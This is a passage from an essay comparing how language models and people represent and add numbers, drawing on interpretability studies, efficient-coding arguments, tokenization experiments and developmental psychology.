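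The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also turned up in texts without sums. In a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of publication. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Haiku uses the same mechanism wherever addition gives the next number, as Llama does with months.

### How people add

Adults know most sums of two single digits, such as 7 + 5, by heart. For the rest, they may count on or regroup, for instance by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. They add larger numbers in steps. To add 27 + 45 by the school method, they start with 7 + 5 = 12, write down the 2, carry the 1, and add 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Without paper, many people start with the tens, 20 + 40 = 60, and then add 12.

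People also estimate, which lets them reject 27 + 45 = 172 at a glance, but they need longer to reject 27 + 45 = 74. Brain damage can impair exact calculation while sparing estimation. One patient accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Experiments with bilinguals suggest that exact sums depend more on language than estimates do. People who had practised exact sums in one language were slower to answer them in the other, but switching languages did not slow their approximate answers.

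The resemblance between people and models is most convincing here. Zhou and colleagues could also damage exactness and rough size separately in GPT-2-XL, the first by removing its fast waves and the second by removing its slow ones. People and models both seem to need this combination of exactness and rough size because neither has a number line precise enough for exact sums. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.11 who added 27 and 45 on a noisy number line would get exactly 72 only about 7 percent of the time.

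But people can't be using Haiku's method with that noisy line. Even if they knew the answer ended in 2, their estimate from the line would be within 5 of the answer only about 61 percent of the time. They need to add the tens exactly or estimate from rounded numerals such as 25 + 45, both of which use digits.

Haiku's memorised facts also resemble a child's up to a point. Its link from 6 and 9 to 5 is part of the addition table that children learn, but a child learns that 6 + 9 is 15 and has to carry the 1. Haiku's last-digit path keeps only the 5, because the rough estimate of the sum's size already includes the extra ten. GPT-J also has no obvious step for carrying, and its errors of exactly 10 don't track which sums need a carry. So if either model answered 62 to 27 + 45, it would look as if it had forgotten to carry, as a child might, but the cause would be different.

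Large problems are another case where people and models behave alike, seemingly for different reasons. People answer 8 + 7 more slowly than 2 + 3 and make more mistakes on it, probably because they practise small sums more and calculate large ones more often. Having to carry slows them further. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama also make more mistakes with larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace this in GPT-J to its general bias towards smaller answers. Extra steps don't explain it, because GPT-J passes 2 + 3 and 87 + 96 through the same 28 layers before it starts to answer.

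People tend to reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, so they seem to use parity to check an answer they have been given. In Llama, by contrast, the two parity neurons help produce the answer.

Longer numbers may bring models closer to the school method. GPT-J and Llama 3 read each number in these experiments as one token, so they never had to line up columns. A model that reads one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B, must first assemble the number or add it piece by piece. *Close enough?* (2026) describes Wen and colleagues' account of sums with about ten digits, in which the model keeps a hidden signal for the carry. Noise sometimes pushes this signal across the boundary between two digits, and the result is off by one. A person who forgets a carry makes a similar mistake in the next column, but the cause is a forgotten step rather than noise in a continuous signal.

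Haiku's description of its method as column addition repeats what people write about addition and does not match the two paths it uses. The description can be accurate for a model that writes out its working. Such a model writes down the carry and reads it back, much as a person does with a pencil, so its internal circuits compute only the small sum in each column.

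## Tracing both codes to text and tokenization

People and language models may compress large numbers for the same reason or for unrelated ones. A shared cause, unlike a coincidence, would give researchers some reason to expect the resemblance to hold for untested numbers and tasks. The periodic code's periods of 2, 5 and 10 would also seem less foreign if they came from the way people write numbers.

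### Giving common numbers more room

The usual explanation for compression is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to the most frequent inputs. Neuroscientists have used this idea to explain how light-sensing cells in flies respond to their surroundings, and Cacioli applies it to language models.

Suppose a system stores numbers as positions on a line of fixed length, and reads every position with the same small error. Let *q*(*n*) be the position of the number *n*, and *p*(*n*) its frequency. The slope *q*′(*n*) is then the room that the line gives to *n*. The line carries the most information if the system uses every stretch of it equally often, so the room should be proportional to the frequency:

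*q*′(*n*) = *c* *p*(*n*)

If frequency falls as 1/*n*, adding up the room gives a logarithmic line:

*q*(*n*) = *c* ∫ (1/*n*) d*n* = *c* ln *n* + constant

For example, 100 is then a tenth as common as 10 and takes up a tenth as much space. But there are ten times as many numbers between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges are the same length.

To see whether text meets this condition, Cacioli counted the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found 6,046,515 mentions. The frequency of each number *n* fell as 1/*n*^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/*n*, arguing that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 should lead to roughly logarithmic compression.

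That range is too generous. If frequency falls as 1/*n*^α and α is not 1, the same derivation gives a scale based on *n*^(1−α). Here is where the number 30 would lie on a line from 1 to 1,000:

| Frequency falls as | Best scale | Position of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | *n* | 3% |
| 1/*n*^0.5 | *n*^0.5 | 15% |
| 1/*n*^0.77 | *n*^0.23 | 31% |
| 1/*n* | ln *n* | 49% |
| 1/*n*^1.5 | −1/*n*^0.5 | 84% |
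| 1/*n*² | −1/*n* | 97% |

Cacioli's count predicts a scale of *n*^0.23, but the exponent that best fitted the distances between hidden states was about 0.01, which puts 30 at 48 percent. The models therefore compress numbers more than their frequency in the web documents would justify. (All three instruction-trained models came out at the same 0.01, so the fitting procedure may simply not have gone any lower.)

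Cacioli suggests two reasons for the extra compression. Models don't have the metabolic limits on how finely a brain can encode things, and they have to fit numbers into the same few thousand values as everything else they represent. The first reason implies that models have more room to encode numbers than brains do, which is in tension with the second, that they have too little. The first is also hard to reconcile with efficient coding, which derives compression from limited precision and so implies that a system with fewer limits needs less of it.

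Frequency may affect the spacing of a number line, but something else must determine the order of the numbers. Cacioli also tested 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings and hardly reflected their frequencies.

The evidence is also correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. A direct test would train models on texts in which large numbers are unusually common or rare, and check whether the spacing changes. The existing data do show that the compression comes from the initial training on text, because it was at least as strong in the base version of Llama as in the version trained to follow instructions.

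### Number words and the minds behind them

The text that models learn from was written by people, whose own sense of number may have shaped it. In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) compared how often number words appear across seven languages and cultures. Larger numbers were generally rarer in all of them, with local peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Dehaene and Mehler considered whether sampling, notation or the environment explained this, but they favoured a psychological explanation, that people use small numbers more because they represent large ones less precisely. On this view, compression in the mind causes the pattern in the text.

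*The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) found that the frequency of the numbers from 1 to 99 in books in six languages fell as about 1/*n*², with almost the same profile for numerals written in digits. This fall is much steeper than in Cacioli's count, perhaps because the texts and the range of numbers differed. If the same pattern continued up to 1,000, efficient coding would predict a scale far more compressed than a logarithmic one.

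The prediction also depends on the system's goal. If the goal is to minimize the average size of its errors, the best amount of room for each number is proportional to the square root of its frequency. Frequencies that fall as 1/*n*² then give an exactly logarithmic line, while Cacioli's count gives a line on which position grows as *n*^0.61, which is closer to even spacing. So efficient coding is a good reason to expect some compression, but it doesn't yet predict how much.

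Pajot and colleagues also found that numbers are more common if they are easy to build from smaller ones. In all six languages, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 is more common than 34. The frequency of the individual words can't explain this, because "four" is in the more common number of the first pair but the rarer number of the second. Number words also don't always match real quantities. The centipede's English name gives it a hundred legs and its French name a thousand, though some species have as few as 28. Other researchers think people need small numbers more often, and both explanations may be partly right.

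The use of number words in text also resembles the mental number line. Rinaldi and Marelli (2020), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, examined word embeddings, lists of values that a small network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Among the English words from "two" to "twenty", the distance between two embeddings correlated at 0.76 with the difference between the numbers. Embedding measures also predicted the ratio of the two numbers, and the same was true in eight other languages, including Esperanto. Rinaldi and Marelli conclude that people's approximate sense of number shapes how they use number words.

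Their data fit that conclusion but don't require it. The frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in ratio, and adding the embeddings raised this only to 85 percent, so word frequency could explain much of the pattern, whatever the reason some number words are more frequent than others. But if Rinaldi and Marelli are right, models inherit compression from the people who wrote their training text. That would weaken Shah and colleagues' argument that language alone can supply a number line, since language might contain the line only because the people who produced it already had one in their minds.

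People also have sources of compression that models lack. One is the perceptual system that, as Krajcsi and colleagues note, handles quantities without numerals. Its limits may explain its errors. Cheyette and Piantadosi, in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, derived both near-perfect recognition of up to four objects and growing errors for larger sets from a single limit on how much information a person can encode. If people allocate limited resources efficiently, as *Endogenous precision of the number sense* proposes, their precision should also change with the numbers they expect. Experiments have found that people's estimates do become less precise when the possible numbers cover a wider range, and by different amounts in different tasks.

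The frequency of numerals is the best candidate for a common cause, and it has a measurable effect in people. Krajcsi and Kojouharova compared their results for dots with earlier ones for numerals. People responded faster and more accurately to common numerals. With common numbers of dots they were faster but no more accurate, as if they were answering on less evidence. Frequency therefore seems to affect how well people process numerals, but not how well they perceive quantities. If models compress numbers because of frequency, their resemblance to people is better supported for numerals than for dots.

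### Waves from the company that words keep

Compression and periodicity might both depend on which words appear together, not just how often each one appears. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how co-occurrence can produce waves. In their theory, the similarity of two word embeddings depends on how much more often the words appear near each other than they would by chance. For the names of two months, how much more often depends almost entirely on the interval between the months, whatever the time of year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

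Four seasons are enough to see why the symmetry matters. Suppose each season scores 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The principal components of the embeddings are the patterns that change only in size when multiplied by this table. Multiplying the table by the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (3, 0, −3, 0), which is the same wave three times as large. The wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also triples. Using these two waves as coordinates places spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), all on a circle. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), stays the same size, so it contributes less.

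Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a language model. Years, which don't wrap around, formed an open, bent curve, also as predicted. The circle of months remained even after they deleted all the data on months appearing together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

The theory could apply to numbers, but Karkada and colleagues tested it only on months, years and places. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, the strength of a wave is

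amplitude = √(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²))

where *k* is how fast the wave repeats and σ is how far along the sequence words still tend to appear together. The amplitude falls smoothly as *k* grows, so a wave with a period of 11 should be slightly stronger than one with a period of 10. This accounts for a smooth, curved number line but not for peaks at 2, 5 and 10. To get those, text would have to treat numbers that are ten apart as special, for instance by using 43 in contexts more like those of 53 than of 52.

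The theory also suggests that compression could come from which numbers appear together. If the tendency of two numbers to appear together depended on their ratio, the model's number line would be logarithmic. This would not require the model to economize on precision for rare numbers, and the compression would not have to match how often numbers occur. Rinaldi and Marelli's results make this plausible, but it needs a direct test with numerals.

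### Peaks from frequency, digits from context

Fu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the periodic code. They retrained the Transformer they had compared with the LSTM, either altering the numbers in its training text (a collection of educational web pages) or limiting how much of the text it could process at once. The table shows the κ scores of linear probes that read the last digit from the number embeddings (0 is chance level, 100 is perfect).

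| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| 64 tokens visible at a time | 72 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53 |
| Eight tokens visible at a time | 52 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Two tokens visible at a time | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random by frequency | About 0 |

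The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed in any of these conditions, even when every number in the text was drawn at random from the overall frequencies. Human rounding can explain this. Pajot and colleagues found that multiples of ten are at least ten times as common as their neighbours, so frequency jumps at every tenth number. A model that encodes only which numbers are common will show the same repeating pattern. But 43 and 47 are about equally rare, so frequency is little help in telling whether a number ends in 3 or 7.

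The model needs the surrounding text to encode last digits in a readable form. In the swapped condition, each text received a run of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed each other naturally but no longer fitted the words around them. This lowered κ from 85 to 29. The result for two visible tokens shows how much the model can learn from a single neighbouring token. English ordinals are one likely source of this information, because "rd" follows 3, 23 and 43, while "th" follows 7, 27 and 47. Rounding may be another, since Pajot and colleagues found that multiples of five and ten are more common after "about" than after "exactly".

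Other numbers in the text also contribute to the structure. κ was 45 when the text available to the model never contained two numbers together, and it rose to 77 when the text could contain up to eight. As with the months, the structure has more than one source, so removing one weakens it but doesn't eliminate it.

How clearly a model encodes last digits depends on how it learns as well as on its training text. On the same text, the Transformer reached 85 with one optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and 72 with another, while the word-embedding method word2vec reached only 29.

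Representations from which digits can be read may help a model learn arithmetic later. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on sums with six and nine digits, the one that had seen the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen randomly redrawn numbers. But the faster model had also learned more about numbers in general, so its periodic code may not fully explain the difference.

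### Sums that wrap around at 1,000

Models can also learn the periodic code from arithmetic alone, depending on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained new models only on addition. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the longest took three tokens. In the other, every number and sum fit into one token.

With several tokens, the model has to add in columns, but each column is three digits wide:

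*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

Here *a* and *b* are the tokens in one column and *c* is the token to write below them. For 1,700 + 2,600, the last column is 700 + 600 = 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. The sum in each column wraps around to zero at 1,000, which favours waves that fit a whole number of times into 1,000, such as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. All the models trained on this task developed peaks at these periods, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

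When each number was a single token, no sum in the task exceeded 999, so none wrapped around. The peaks fell at different periods across training runs, and the probes did no better than guessing. The copy of GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition alone also used one token per number, which may be why they found no peaks in it.

The two tasks differ in more than tokenization, since nine-digit sums are far more varied. So Fu and colleagues also trained models on the same six-digit sums with two different tokenizers. The periodic code appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with the one that gave most numbers their own token.

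They then changed the base of the numerals. In base 15, the numeral 23 means two fifteens and three ones, or 33 in base 10. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 10 encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The periods evidently come from the numeral system and not from the quantities, which are the same in any base.

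In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and no remainder was readable. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits arithmetic modulo 10 (2 × 5) or 15 (3 × 5) into smaller independent problems but cannot split arithmetic modulo 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). That explains why a model would gain less from separate circles in base 16, but not why it failed to encode whether a number is odd or even, which the last digit still determines.

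### Human periods in an unfamiliar form

These experiments suggest that the periods reflect human conventions. Text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 because people write in base ten and round to multiples of five and ten, habits that Pajot and colleagues connect with the number of fingers we have. The wrap-around at 1,000 comes from engineers' choice of three-digit tokens, but 1,000 is also a power of ten where people often put a comma. Models trained on numerals written in another base would probably have other periods.

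The circular form, however, doesn't seem to depend on the notation people use. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 also used circles, though it never saw a decimal numeral. Circles seem to be a natural solution for networks that have to add and start again from zero.

Tokenization adds another difference. A person who reads 47 sees the 7, but Llama 3 gets a single token with no visible digits and has to learn from other text that 47 ends in the same digit as 7 and 27. Part of its periodic code recovers information that written digits already show. Single-token numbers can't be the only reason for the code, because Levy and Geva also found it in Mistral 7B, which gets each digit as a separate token.

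The periodic code is therefore best described as derived from human notation, in a form that networks developed themselves. Compression may have a more human origin, if writers' sense of magnitude shaped the text, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. When Fu and colleagues changed the base, the periods changed too, whereas the evidence linking number frequencies to compression in language models is still correlational.

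## Judging whether a different code is a different concept

A model that stores 47 as a point on a helix may have a different concept of 47 from a person's, or the same concept in a different notation. The answer depends on what makes two concepts the same, so measuring the helix more precisely will not settle it. On the content view, two codes express the same concept if they stand for the same number. On the role view, having a concept of 47 means being able to do certain things with it, such as counting out 47 objects or judging whether a crowd is closer to 50 or 500.

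### The same number in another notation

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) argues for separating what a system computes from the format it uses. He points out that 37, XXXVII and the binary numeral 100101 all describe the same number but make different facts about it easy to read. Ordinary numerals make it easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten, but not that 1,024 is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, because it writes 1,024 as a 1 followed by ten zeros, while 1,000 has no such simple pattern.

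Marr explains a cash register at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the numerals and the procedure, and the bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left may follow the same procedure as the cash register, though their hardware is very different. In this scheme, a line and a helix differ at the middle level, but a person and GPT-J could still share the top level.

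Even on the content view, some differences between codes matter. An evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one convert into each other without loss, so they can carry the same content. A circle with a period of 100 can't carry that content alone, because 22 and 122 fall at the same point and no conversion can separate them.

The comparison with numerals has a weakness. XXXVII and 37 stand for the same number because people use both for the same counts and know how to convert between them, but no such convention connects a hidden state to a number. Researchers know that a state belongs to 27 because they entered 27 as the input. If the state stands for 27 in the model, it must do so because of how the model uses it, so the content view still has to appeal to use.

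The way a model uses numbers may not settle which concept it has. Barman and colleagues apply an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the normal sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in their past answers determines whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that correct answers on a limited range of numbers don't show that a model has learned the rule.

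Kripke made this argument about people, so it can't by itself show that models are worse off than people. His own answer was that a community keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a model in a test faces only a fixed list of answers, with nobody to correct it. But developers do correct models during training. The argument remains useful only as practical advice to test a system on numbers outside the range it learned from, in order to find out which rule it follows.

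### What counting adds

Children can recite number words long before they understand them. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* describes a study in which many three-year-olds who could count to five failed to hand over five objects when asked. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, explain that children first learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three". At about three and a half or four, they can count out a set of any size they can count to.

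Even then, children have more to learn. In one experiment, children shared 15 candies equally among three recipients and counted one of the shares. The four-year-olds could not say how many candies the other recipients had, while most five-year-olds could. Children don't grasp that every number has a next one until about five and a half.

On the role view, this is what a concept of 15 consists of, and a model that writes "16" after "15" may be like a two-year-old reciting number words. The network that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on artificial sequences also learned to continue a count, although it had never counted anything. It learned the steps that require carrying later than the others.

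However, the role view does not require a number line. Carey and Barner reject the popular idea that number words get their meaning from approximate magnitudes. A magnitude has no next magnitude, and it can't represent the pairing of one set with another. In an experiment they describe, 60 children who had recently mastered counting learned to pick the picture with ten animals over, say, the one with twenty. When the animals and their positions changed, the children were right only 52 percent of the time. Adults do little better with large numbers. When they see two sets of dots and have to choose the one that matches a number word, they perform near chance, even if one set is twice the size of the other.

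A model could have the concept of an integer even if its number line were strange or missing. Carey and Barner think numerals become intuitive when they are connected to magnitudes. Without that connection, people have trouble with temperatures in Fahrenheit, prices in a foreign currency, or binary numerals.

Counting objects is less clearly essential. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, responds to the view that a mathematical symbol gets its content entirely from its place in a system. On that view, the natural numbers need only a first number, the ideas of the next and previous number, and mathematical induction, so a model that reasoned correctly with these would have the concept without ever having handled an object. Carey replies that counting already contains parts of these ideas and helps give meaning to symbols that start out nearly empty.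 This is a good account of how children might acquire the concept, but it doesn't show that a system that learned about numbers another way has a different concept.

In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) distinguishes a concept from a person's beliefs about it and asks which parts of the concept's role in thought determine its content. Text-only models are at a disadvantage if counting objects is one of those parts, but they may not be if it is only how children learn those parts.

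Not all psychologists think counting is central to how children build number concepts. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts Carey's account. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Spelke proposes instead that children discover the natural numbers by learning a language, especially nouns, number words and the rules for combining them in phrases such as "three dogs". Language models may satisfy the linguistic part of this account, but they don't have the innate systems that it also requires.

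Text also contains things to count, such as the words in a list. In a written version of the request for five objects, a model has to produce exactly 17 asterisks. A written version of the candy test tells the model that each of 17 cups has its own saucer and asks how many saucers there are. Success would not show that the model can see a set of 17 things, but Carey and Barner's evidence suggests that people don't get the concept from sight either.

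Marr adds a reason to test systems at their limits, which is that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways there.

### One number in many scripts

If a model has a single concept of seven, then 7, "seven" and the Hindi numeral ७ should all activate it. The evidence from inside models is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that digits and number words occupy separate regions but are arranged similarly. Levy and Geva's digit probes worked only partly on number words. Wu and colleagues found neurons with bell-shaped response curves, some of which responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen".

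In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can calculate in other scripts. They gave nine models 336 arithmetic problems, written in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. The five small models did so badly that the analysis focuses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Switching from ordinary digits to other scripts cut these four models' accuracy by 66 to 87 percent on average.

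Inability to read the numerals doesn't explain most of this. All four models translated 30 test numbers perfectly from ten of the scripts, including Devanagari (used for Hindi), Bengali, Thai and Tamil. Yet those same scripts made arithmetic much harder. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much each script reduced accuracy in three of the models, adjusting for the number of tokens per digit. They left out Gemini because it got so few problems right. Devanagari divided the odds of a correct answer by about 7, and Tamil by about 30. A model that gets a problem right 90 percent of the time in ordinary digits would get it right about 55 percent of the time in Devanagari and about 23 percent in Tamil.

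Telling the models the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Accuracy rose substantially when the word for the operation, such as "plus", was in a language that uses the script. It rose most when the prompt also included a table matching the script's digits to ordinary ones.

This doesn't test number concepts alone, because the models also had to answer in the same script as the question. A model could represent ७ exactly as it represents 7, add correctly, and still fail by writing the sum in ordinary digits. This could also explain why the language of the operation mattered, since an English "plus" might prompt an answer in ordinary digits. Accepting answers in any script would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from answering in the wrong one.

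The Chinese problems were also a different kind of test, because their numerals included characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand and so worked more like number words than like a new set of digits.

People who didn't know the digits would fail too, and they would also want the table. But someone who can translate a numeral can translate the whole sum, add in familiar digits, and translate the result back. The prompts asked for only the answer, so the models couldn't write down these steps.

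On the content view, patching would provide the decisive evidence. If the state for ७ could replace the state for 7 in a sum without changing the answer, both numerals would lead to one code. On the role view, a failure to calculate counts for more, although the binary example shows that people can't use every notation equally well either. The failure may also be easy to repair. Yuchi and colleagues trained their seven models further on comparisons between ordinary and scientific notation, and average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 percent. Probes could already read the right answer from the hidden states before this training, so the models probably learned to use information they already had.

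Punctuation can cause errors even when the digits are familiar. When the models had to answer in the same format as the question, they did worst with numbers such as 922.436,38, a common European format. Reddy and colleagues found that in training text, groups of digits separated by points often belong to internet addresses, which look like numbers but have no magnitude.

### 911 compared with 912 and 811

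A model has to keep a number apart from the string of digits that stands for it. Marjieh and colleagues tested this by comparing their six models' similarity ratings with two measures of distance. The edit distance is the smallest number of single digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The log-linear distance depends on magnitude:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|ln *x* − ln *y*|)

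This is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (Marjieh and colleagues added a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for zero.)

| Pair | Edit distance | Log-linear distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 911 and 912 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 911 and 811 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 911 and 899 | 3 | 0.013 |

The numbers 912 and 811 each differ from 911 by one digit, so as strings they are equally close to it. In magnitude, 811 is about 100 times further from 911 than 912 is. The number 899 differs from 911 in all three digits, but it is much closer to 911 in magnitude than 811 is.

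The six models' ratings reflected both magnitude and the strings, but magnitude mattered more. On average, log-linear distance alone accounted for 61 percent of the variation, edit distance alone for 21 percent, and the two together for 73 percent. Replacing log-linear distance with an evenly spaced one reduced the combined figure to 57 percent.

Context changed the mixture but did not remove either part. Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as int(911) or str(911), which in programming mark a whole number and a string of characters. Marking them as strings raised the share for edit distance alone to 31 percent, and marking them as whole numbers lowered it to 16 percent.

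These ratings are weaker evidence of a non-human concept than they seem. Marjieh and colleagues asked how similar two numbers were without saying in what respect, and they didn't collect human ratings for the same pairs. A person might reasonably call 911 and 811 similar because they share two digits. People also use the separate digits when they only need the magnitude, as their difficulty comparing 47 and 62 shows.

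A practical decision leaves less room for interpretation. The models had to imagine needing a compound with a concentration of 785 parts per million, and choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. Across thousands of such problems, the models chose the wrong tube this often:

| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
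| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Marjieh and colleagues attribute the errors to string similarity. But the wrong tube always had the more similar string, so a model that guessed would choose it half the time and appear to have a string bias. Llama 3.1 8B was not far from that rate with five-digit numbers. Separating the two explanations would require wrong answers that don't resemble the target, such as 642 for a target of 785.

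GPT-4o's similarity ratings tracked string similarity much more closely than Llama 3.1 70B's did (edit distance alone accounted for 36 percent of the variation, against 11 percent), but it made almost no errors with the test tubes. The resemblance between the strings 685 and 785 can evidently affect a model's similarity ratings without causing errors when the task is about quantity, as one would hope for in a person.

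Embedding models turn a piece of text into a single list of values, which search engines can compare with others. They do this without a task that determines which measure of similarity to use. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that similarity followed the spelling of numbers more closely than their numerical distance in 19 of 24 such models. Cacioli found that magnitude matters more than digit count in larger language models, but these models could still have the same problem, because spelling can affect the similarity of numbers with the same digit count. For example, 899 shares its first digit with 811 but is closer in value to 912.

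On the content view, a mixed code is acceptable as long as the model can separate the number from the string. Llama 3.1 8B can do this at least partly. Probes trained on its hidden states produced one set of distances that correlated at 0.92 with log-linear distance and another that correlated at 0.65 with edit distance. The role view gives more weight to the test-tube task, because one use of a concept of magnitude is choosing the nearest quantity. GPT-4o meets that standard, but Llama 3.1 8B does not.

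### Beyond the whole numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to the numbers from 0 to 99. A model could produce those states from a general formula or could have learned them one by one. Both possibilities give the same states inside that range but different states outside it, much like addition and quus.

Negative numbers would make a good test, because the angle for −3 in the hidden state would show which code the model uses. On a circle with a period of 10, each step is 36°, so the formula puts −3 at −108°, which is the same as 252°, the angle of 7. Adding 5, at 180°, gives 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the angle of 2, the correct answer. A code built from written digits would instead put −3 at 108°, the angle of 3. Adding 5 would then give 288°, the angle of 8, unless the model had a separate procedure for the minus sign.

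The two codes also represent fractions differently. The formula puts 2.5 halfway between 2 and 3 on the circle with period 10, and halfway between even and odd on the circle with period 2. A digit code would put the 2 and the 5 on separate circles. Levy and Geva expect their digit code to extend to fractions, but they tested only natural numbers. Yuchi and colleagues used only positive exponents, so numbers such as 10⁻³ are also untested. Using a separate circle for each decimal digit would not make a model inhuman, because the individual digits of decimals mislead people too.

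Like zero, negative numbers have no place on a purely logarithmic line. Networks can also have trouble with zero for other reasons. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), models built like GPT-2 learned arithmetic with positive single digits but failed to extend it to zero, whether or not they had first learned from ordinary text. Those that had learned from text needed only about half as many examples of zero to catch up, so language seems to help. Failing to arrive at zero unaided is little evidence of an alien concept, since the Romans also wrote numbers without it. Larger models can have trouble with negative numbers too. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Jobanputra and colleagues, who found that subtraction errors increased substantially when the result was negative.

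Tests with very large numbers are the hardest of these to interpret. Reddy and colleagues started with 500 arithmetic problems and dropped 109 because their numbers were so large that every model failed them in a preliminary test. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should get worse only gradually, as its memory or precision ran out.

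Such failures may occur partly because no single hidden state holds all of a long number, as the probes of Štefánik and colleagues suggest. People don't hold a 30-digit number in mind all at once either. They add such numbers on paper, column by column, so a fair comparison would let the model write out its steps too. On the content view, success would count if the same procedure worked at any length, including lengths the model had never seen. On the role view, a simpler test would be to ask the model what comes after a number written as 40 nines. A six-year-old who knows that every number has a next one will know that this number does too, even if the child can't name it.
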